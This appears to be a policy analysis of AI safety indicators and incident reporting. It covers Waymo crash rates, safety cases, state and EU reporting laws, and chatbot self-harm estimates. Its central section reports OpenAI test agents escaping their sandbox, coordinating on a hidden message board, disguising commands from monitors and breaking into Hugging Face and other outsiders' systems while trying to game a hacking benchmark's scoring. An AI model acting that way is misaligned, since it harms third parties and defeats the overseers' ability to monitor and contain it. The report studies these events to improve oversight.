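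The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published the one substantial outside check on Waymo's figures in July 2026, a study covering about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This 68 per cent reduction is smaller than the 82 per cent Waymo reports, but the two are compatible because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes and a different set of miles. Together they make it unlikely that Waymo's advantage is only a result of how the company does its calculations.

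The IIHS result is less reassuring about individual cities, because an overall rate can easily hide an exception. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as one. If a tenth of the miles came from a city where robotaxis crashed as often as people, at 4.06 crashes per million miles, and the rate everywhere else was 0.97, the overall rate would still be 1.28. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the study and points out that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

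### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

Injury crashes are common enough to measure, but deaths are not. The usual tool for an event that has not yet happened is the "rule of three". Suppose an event has probability *p* in each mile and the miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without the event is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and take natural logarithms:

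*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. That leaves:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With no events in *n* units of exposure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

Human drivers in the United States have a fatality rate of around 1 per 100 million miles. An automated driving company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used a human rate of 1.09 and calculated 275 million miles. Injury crashes are more frequent, at 3.8 per million miles, so the same calculation gives only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

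The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so the required distance rises to 470 million miles after one death and 630 million after two. The California Assembly briefing gives a total of two deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021 across all the driverless companies. If both had involved Waymo's cars, its rate over 271 million miles would be about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, with an upper bound of 2.3. The best estimate would be lower than the human rate, but a rate twice the human one would still be possible.

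These distances are only enough to show that a rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, or 9.6 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Waymo would need 48 years to cover that distance at 50 million miles a quarter.

The human fatality rate is also changing. NHTSA's preliminary estimates for the first half of 2026 show fewer deaths despite more driving, and the second-lowest half-year rate on record (Automotive Fleet, *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026*, 2026). The lower the human rate, the more miles an automated fleet must drive to show that it is as safe. The national rate is only a rough benchmark for a particular service because it includes country roads and motorways that a city robotaxi may never use.

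The cars also change, so adding up 271 million miles assumes that the early miles are still informative about today's software. If a company rewrote its system every quarter and counted only the new version's miles, 50 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. Frontier AI developers have the same problem because they replace their models every few months.

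An 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes does not necessarily mean an 82 per cent reduction in deaths, though deaths may turn out to fall by roughly that much. Frequency can be a poor guide to severity, as with runway incursions, and the crashes that remain after software has prevented the ordinary ones may not have the usual mix of severities.

### The freeway suspension

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. After the ban, it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

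Nobody was hurt and nothing crashed, so this problem could not have shown up in any injury rate or in the federal crash count. The injury rate was accurate, but the problem was still serious enough for the state to restrict the cars. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) describes another problem these measures can miss. In July, the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient could die without the robotaxi ever appearing in a crash report.

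Miles are also the wrong denominator for mistakes at road closures. A car may drive thousands of miles between closures, so even frequent mistakes would look rare per mile. If a fleet drove 10 million freeway miles, met 500 closures and wrongly entered 5 of them, its rate of one mistake per 2 million miles would sound excellent, even though it wrongly entered one in every 100 closures.

### Indicators that test a safety case

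An indicator for closures would make more sense as a test of a specific promise. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, uses the term "safety performance indicator" in this way. The standard is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in that argument still holds.

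A safety case for driverless freeway travel might include the claim that the car wrongly enters at most 1 in 10,000 of the closures it encounters. The company supports the claim with tests before launch, then counts wrong entries on the road. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 closures without a wrong entry to show this with 95 per cent confidence, so much of the initial support would have to come from simulation and closed-track tests. Disproving the claim takes less data, since five wrong entries in 500 closures would be enough, even if none caused harm.

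Under UL 4600 the threshold comes from the safety argument, whereas ICAO's method calculates an alert level from an indicator's past values. If the cars have wrongly entered 1 closure in 100 since launch, this rate won't trigger an alert level based on their history. Under UL 4600 the same record contradicts the claim from the start, and the company has to fix the car, restrict where it drives or find a different argument for its safety.

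California's new rules require companies applying for a driverless testing permit to describe their safety case and the evidence for it. The California DMV had proposed that they also send a revised version within ten business days of any material change, but dropped this after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. The DMV can still ask for an update, but it may not know when a change has made one necessary.

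*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes using software to keep a safety case's argument up to date. It combines UL 4600's indicators with safety arguments that a computer can check, a technique from the autonomous vehicle industry. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer can trace which claims depended on it and decide what to revise. The paper demonstrates the method on a template safety case for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

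For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it cannot complete a certain type of attack. The indicator would be the model's success rate on a set of test attacks, with a limit of 5 per cent. Six months later, someone builds better tools for the model, and the rate rises to 20 per cent. The model has not changed and nobody has reported an attack, but the claim that justified the release is now false. The developer would need to restrict access or show that other safeguards are enough.

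Tying indicators to the claims in a safety case seems to be the most useful practice AI developers can take from automated driving, because it doesn't require waiting for harm or having a shared measure of use, which general-purpose AI still lacks. However, Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the initial safety case still has to be correct, especially for the most severe risks. If it didn't include a claim about road closures, no indicator would cross its threshold when a car drove into one.

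## The Hugging Face breach: what counts as an AI incident or near miss

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to, and it describes the episode as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking computer systems without authorisation. California has required developers to report critical AI safety incidents since January 2026, but a state official told legislators that this one fell below the threshold. Counting incidents requires first deciding which events qualify, and existing rules for AI differ widely on this.

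### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them got around both restrictions.

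OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing. Most already had the answers they needed, and the extra check they were worried about did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

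According to OpenAI's separate technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into software belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an account belonging to a customer of another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

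OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were getting out of hand:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the centre of its coverage.
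- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the message board.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

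Continuing the test after the 27 June alert was a legitimate outcome under ICAO's approach, and it might even have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. They seem not to have known about the late May observation, which would have made the June alert look like part of a pattern.

The outside investigation confirms only part of this story. OpenAI limited its scope to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning, and also excluded the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did in July. It has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how the company handled the warnings, although that account is not flattering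 to OpenAI.

### Counting the same events in different ways

Whether an event counts as an incident or only a near miss depends on which harm the rule has in mind. Suppose a program counts an incident whenever an agent enters or uses an outsider's systems without permission. It might classify the events of those two months like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Near miss |
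| 26 May | Agents in an unrelated research project use other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | Incident |
| 26–27 June | Agents take over an internal software service, and staff let the test continue | Near miss |
| 4 July | Agents' activity crashes that service | Near miss |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and use the systems or accounts of two other outsiders | Incident |
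| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Near miss |

That makes two incidents and four near misses. If damage to the developer's own systems also counts as harm, the takeover, the crash and the events of 19 July become incidents, making five incidents and one near miss. If an incident requires a death or an injury, there were no incidents, and the Hugging Face breach was at most a near miss.

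The number of incidents also depends on the unit of counting. The July break-in could be counted as one incident, as three (one for each outside organisation or customer), or as 700 (one for each agent). A single record is probably best for tracking causes, because one set of weaknesses lay behind the whole attack. But the program should include the number of agents and victims in that record, so that an attack by 700 agents can be distinguished from an attack by one.

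It is tempting to use agents as the exposure denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent. That figure averages over very different situations, though. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

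(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Most of the exposure came from agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks. As a leading indicator, a developer could track the share of its test tasks that no model has ever solved, and reduce that share before any agent misbehaved.

### How four laws treat the breach

When a law defines an AI incident, developers cannot choose their own definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American states that have enacted reporting duties for frontier AI. The European Union also has a reporting duty.

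| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Does it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Probably not |
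| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Probably not |
| European Union, AI Act | "Serious incidents", including death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property | Without undue delay | Disputed; OpenAI notified the regulator |

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
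2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A California State Assembly analysis summarises catastrophic risks as those that would lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach killed or injured nobody, and no one has estimated its cost at close to $1 billion, so it doesn't fit any of the first three categories.

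Deception is less clear-cut. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. Because ExploitGym tests hacking, a lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test designed to provoke it, but would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove from one episode.

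Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. SB 53 also became narrower in the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported at the time that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

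New York and Illinois will speed up reporting without widening it much. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe both states' definitions as essentially the same as California's, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. Events outside those definitions still won't have to be reported under these laws.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but the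 guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that depend on severity. Companies that follow the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this approach with New York's single deadline.

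OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Europe's vaguer rule has therefore led to more official scrutiny than California's.

### Zero incidents or dozens

The Hugging Face breach was one of several such events in 2026. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

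Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition. On that reading, the publicly known cases from 2026 include no reportable incidents. The California governor's office, meanwhile, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents acted against the clear intentions of their developers or users.

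Both totals can be correct. A regulator using the narrow definition would see a count that stays at zero, as it might in a very safe industry, while one using the broad definition would see a serious problem.

Even the broad total is a minimum. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many containment failures companies have not disclosed. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the state may also have received some that the public has not heard about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

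### What happens to a report

The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public may also report, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The state must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

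From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This could become California's first official indicator of AI safety. Under the current definition, the count will most likely be zero or close to it, and readers will need to know the definition to interpret it. The law does not require the summary to include a denominator, so readers may be unable to convert the count into a rate.

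Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers. If the summary described one break-in at an outside company during a hacking test, most readers would know which developer was involved. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it may publish little more than the number of incidents.

California receives a second set of information that could be more useful to its officials. Under a rule quoted on the page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, whether or not an incident has happened. These summaries are also confidential, and each company decides how to make its assessment, so they probably can't be added together.

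European reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The public and competing developers do not automatically see them, so one company could spend months fixing a weakness that another still has.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, might help with this. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but according to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the promise would not have covered Gemini's three break-ins. The alerts could spread warnings quickly, but they will not produce a consistent count of incidents unless the signatories also agree on what "serious" means.

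### The case for reporting near misses

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already pointed out that public databases of AI incidents recorded harms from released systems but left out near misses. The Hugging Face breach illustrates this problem, because the near misses in May and June preceded it and involved some of the same behaviour.

A near-miss rule might have made a difference, depending partly on its reporting deadline. Under a 15-day deadline, a report of the late May observation would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour deadline, but not until 12 July under a 15-day deadline, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A state office might not have understood the report or acted on it, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what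 had happened and decide how serious it was, and the company could have connected the two events then.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Most correspond to something that went wrong, or nearly did, in the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | Its bearing on the breach |
|---|---|
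| Make near misses reportable | This would bring in the warnings of May and June |
| Include training, testing and internal use | All of the agents' activity took place there |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR took part at OpenAI's invitation and on agreed terms |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone had linked it to OpenAI |
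| Specify the data developers must keep | METR's datasets missed a small part of the activity |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | A company might report a worrying alert before it knows the full story |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but METR's remit did not include checking it |

The first two recommendations would change the count the most. The data requirement may matter nearly as much, because an investigator cannot reconstruct a near miss from records that a company has deleted, and a near miss leaves no victim with records of its own.

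GovAI's proposals leave open how a regulator should set up the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks that problem into seven choices: the goal of the policy, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident to include, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The paper draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

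These choices depend on one another. If the goal is to punish negligence, compulsory reports of actual harm make sense, and anonymity would get in the way. To learn from near misses, the regulator needs many small reports from people who are not afraid to send them. SB 53 mostly uses a threshold of actual harm, although its purpose is closer to learning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A law that collects evidence only after a death or a catastrophe will collect very little for that purpose. The paper treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

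California now seems likely to move towards a wider duty. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 November the state published recommendations that Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. They include:

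- expanded reporting of safety incidents;
- baseline standards that the state sets, in place of companies' own;
- independent testing throughout training, development and release;
- verified procedures for containing and shutting down a model, with state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Legislators would still have to turn these recommendations into law. For indicators, independent testing during training may matter as much as the wider reporting duty, because someone outside the company could notice events that the company missed or chose not to report.

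### The case against a broad duty

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has a point, because a duty to report every unexpected action would make the important cases hard to find. AI agents often cheat on their tasks, and OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it sees consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites.

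If a developer runs 50,000 test agents a week and one in 500 tries to act outside its permitted limits, that produces 100 events a week, or 5,200 a year. Sorting them at 15 minutes each would take 1,300 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Fully investigating every event would be impractical, because at METR's $400,000 in computing credits per investigation, it would cost about $2 billion a year. If six developers each sent 5,200 individual reports a year, a state office that must review every one would receive 600 a week.

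So volume and cost are reasons not to investigate every event or report every one to the state, but they aren't reasons to leave near misses unrecorded. METR itself proposes that companies log these events systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. A regulator could ask for monthly totals of minor events, and for individual reports only when an agent gets past a safeguard meant to contain it or reaches an outsider's systems.

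Defining a reportable AI incident will take longer than it might seem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the problem with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. A broad duty to report AI incidents could be delayed in the same way. California might do better to start with a few events that are easy to recognise, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and add to the list later.

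Liability is the harder objection to answer. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but its reporting section does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The form also requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a cautious lawyer would read as an admission of wrongdoing. California's attorney general has already announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and the same office enforces SB 53's civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law.

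GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Aviation's protection for voluntary reports offers a partial model, but AI reports usually come from companies, which, unlike pilots, may have commercial reasons to take risks. A safe harbour that excused whatever a company reported would let it gain immunity just by filing a report. It seems better to bar the state from using the report as evidence but still let it prove negligence by other means.

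Confidentiality makes it safer for companies to report near misses, but it weakens the pressure to improve and prevents outsiders from checking the count. A detailed report could describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it early would help attackers. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from its models' reasoning. METR acknowledged that its own report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. Delaying publication would address the risk from unfixed flaws, but it would not resolve concerns about trade secrets or embarrassment.

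### When more reports are good news

If California or OpenAI starts counting near misses, the count will probably rise sharply at first. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its models' written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Tests like those in July used to run without this monitoring. The company will therefore find more near misses this winter than last spring even if its agents behave exactly as before. An executive who took the rise as a sign of failure could easily discourage the people whose monitoring produced it.

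A program can estimate the true number of events if it knows how much it is missing:

estimated events = reports ÷ (share of runs monitored × share of events the monitor catches × share of catches that staff report)

Suppose a developer monitors 20 per cent of its agent runs in the first quarter, the monitor detects 80 per cent of the events in those runs, and staff report half of the detected events. The developer receives 80 reports, which implies 1,000 events across all runs. In the second quarter, it monitors 90 per cent of runs at the same detection rate and logs every detected event automatically. It receives 504 reports, which implies 700 events. Reports have risen more than sixfold even though events have fallen by 30 per cent.

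The developer knows the first share from its own records and can measure the second by staging events, much as airport security staff test scanners by trying to carry fake weapons past them. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 staged escapes, its catch rate is about 80 per cent, at least for escapes that resemble the staged ones.

The formula fails when the unmonitored runs are unlike the rest, as they were at OpenAI. After the breach, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate by more than a hundredfold. If 900,000 of a million runs were monitored and had one event per 100,000 runs, a perfect monitor would find 9 events, and the formula would give an estimated total of 10. But if the 100,000 unmonitored runs were a hundred times riskier, with one event per 1,000,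 they would have another 100 events. Monitoring 90 per cent of runs would then miss 100 of the 109 events.

To tell better reporting from worse safety, then, a program needs more than a running total. For each event it should record:

- when the event happened, as well as when someone found it, so that a search through old records does not make the current month look bad;
- the kind of run, and how many runs of that kind the monitor covered;
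- who or what noticed first, whether a monitor, an employee or an outsider;
- how far the agent got, and which safeguard stopped it;
- the underlying cause, so that 700 agents exploiting one weakness do not look like 700 separate problems;
- the version of the definition and of the monitor in use at the time.

These details help distinguish better reporting from worsening safety. Better reporting should mostly add minor events that a safeguard stopped early, many of them in newly monitored runs, and outsiders should be the first to notice a smaller share of events. If safety is getting worse, agents get further before anything stops them, and the rate of events rises even in runs that the developer was already monitoring. To check for this, a developer can compare only the kinds of run that it monitored in both periods with the same monitor, much as retailers compare sales only at shops that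 were open in both years.

OpenAI did something close to this after the breach, when it reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved. Using its monitors, the company found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. Because OpenAI reviewed the whole run afterwards, better reporting is unlikely to explain the rise. If the company had tracked that rate during training, it would have had a precursor indicator before the model took the hacking test.

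## Chatbots and self-harm: estimating a rate without shared usage data

OpenAI could compare its agents' behaviour early and late in a training run because it had records of the whole run. Outsiders who want to know whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous have only news stories, lawsuits and whatever the companies choose to publish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses this kind of material to study, as its main example, people who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds in a year, while the average conversation became much safer.

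### A question that contains its denominator

Analysts using the framework first specify who is exposed, to what, which harmful events to count, and over what period, much as doctors do when they frame clinical questions. For self-harm, they take the conversations in a calendar year in which US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

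The wording defines both parts of the rate before anyone looks at data. The exposure is the number of conversations in which self-harm comes up, and the harm is the number of those in which the chatbot responds badly. A bad response counts whether or not the user was hurt, so the estimate doesn't measure deaths or injuries.

Analysts then look for the best available evidence, which the framework sorts into four tiers. Ideally, the analyst takes the number directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings for driverless cars. If there is no such source, the analyst combines partial sources. If there are too few of those, experts suggest a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The resulting rate takes the confidence level of its numerator or denominator, whichever is lower.

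An assessment under the framework can end without a verdict, as it does for AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded breaches at those firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the financial sector rose by about 40 per cent, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

Where both halves can be estimated, their trends give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
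|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: respond urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

The names can mislead. Under a "mitigating" trajectory, total harm can still grow, and it did in the self-harm estimate.

### The American estimate, step by step

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the percentage were unchanged, that would mean about 1.35 million people a week.

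The framework estimates the number of Americans using any chatbot by multiplying ChatGPT's worldwide users by the US share of those users (about 18 per cent), then dividing by ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots. ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from about 75 per cent to a little over 60 per cent. The table shows the calculation for the first and last months.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
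|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Of whom in the United States (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| US weekly users of all chatbots (÷ 75%; ÷ 63%) | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users raising suicide or self-harm each week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Exposed conversations a month (× 52 ÷ 12) | 220,000 | 1.58 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 8% |
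| Harmful conversations a month | 133,000 | 126,000 |

In the framework, the share of undesired responses is 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. These figures are an interpretation of OpenAI's test results for successive models.

Adding up the months gives about 4 million exposed conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. At 60 per cent, 2024 had 2.4 million harmful conversations. For 2025, a straight-line rise in use reproduces the published totals closely:

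| Part of 2025 | Exposed conversations | Undesired responses | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| Whole year | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

With the published totals of 4 million and 12 million, the change in harm per exposed conversation is:

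(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56

Each exposed conversation was therefore a little over half as likely to go badly in 2025 as in 2024. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, which would make it a rise of about 76 per cent. Its answer of 0.55 is essentially correct.)

On these inputs, harmful conversations peaked at roughly 640,000 in July 2025 and had fallen by four-fifths by December, to about the level of January 2024, even though chatbots had seven times as many users. A regulator with only the annual figures would see harm rise by two-thirds and would not know that it grew fast for nineteen months and then fell abruptly when OpenAI changed its models. By the framework's own account, its classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period, so it would miss this one in annual data.

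### What the result depends on

User numbers barely affect the main finding, which is the share of exposed conversations that go badly, although much of the work in this estimate goes into counting users. The estimate multiplies exposed conversations by this share to get the number of harmful conversations, so dividing that number by exposed conversations gives the same share, 60 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. User growth affects only how much weight each month gets. If use had been flat throughout 2025, the share would have been 40 per cent.

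So the fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test scores, and OpenAI warns against using them this way. It chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If ordinary conversations went badly a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. The ratio of 0.56 would not change, because the same proportional error in both years cancels out. The trend is therefore more reliable than the totals, and quoting the 4 million as a count of real conversations would be misleading.

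Some errors change over time, though. The framework's percentages imply that the October 2025 model gave 87 per cent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, the default for most of the earlier period. Clinicians who compared the two on difficult self-harm conversations found 52 per cent fewer. If the clinicians' figure applied from August 2025, the share of conversations going badly in 2025 would be about 42 per cent, and the improvement over 2024 would be 29 per cent instead of 44.

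The 0.15 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It counts users, so someone who has five such conversations in a week appears once, and the framework applies a figure from October 2025 to every month since January 2024. These conversations are also difficult to detect. Suppose 0.06 per cent of users have them, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those users but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.15 per cent of all users, roughly two and a half times the true figure. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives, and that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

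### If other chatbots are worse than ChatGPT

The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's rates apply to other companies' chatbots. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT had lost well over a third of chatbot traffic to competitors, and as of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot.

Suppose first that the other companies made no progress, so that 60 per cent of their exposed conversations were still harmful in 2025. They had about 4 million exposed conversations that year, or about a third of the total. Across all companies, about 5.1 million exposed conversations would then have been harmful, or 42 per cent, which is still well below 60 per cent.

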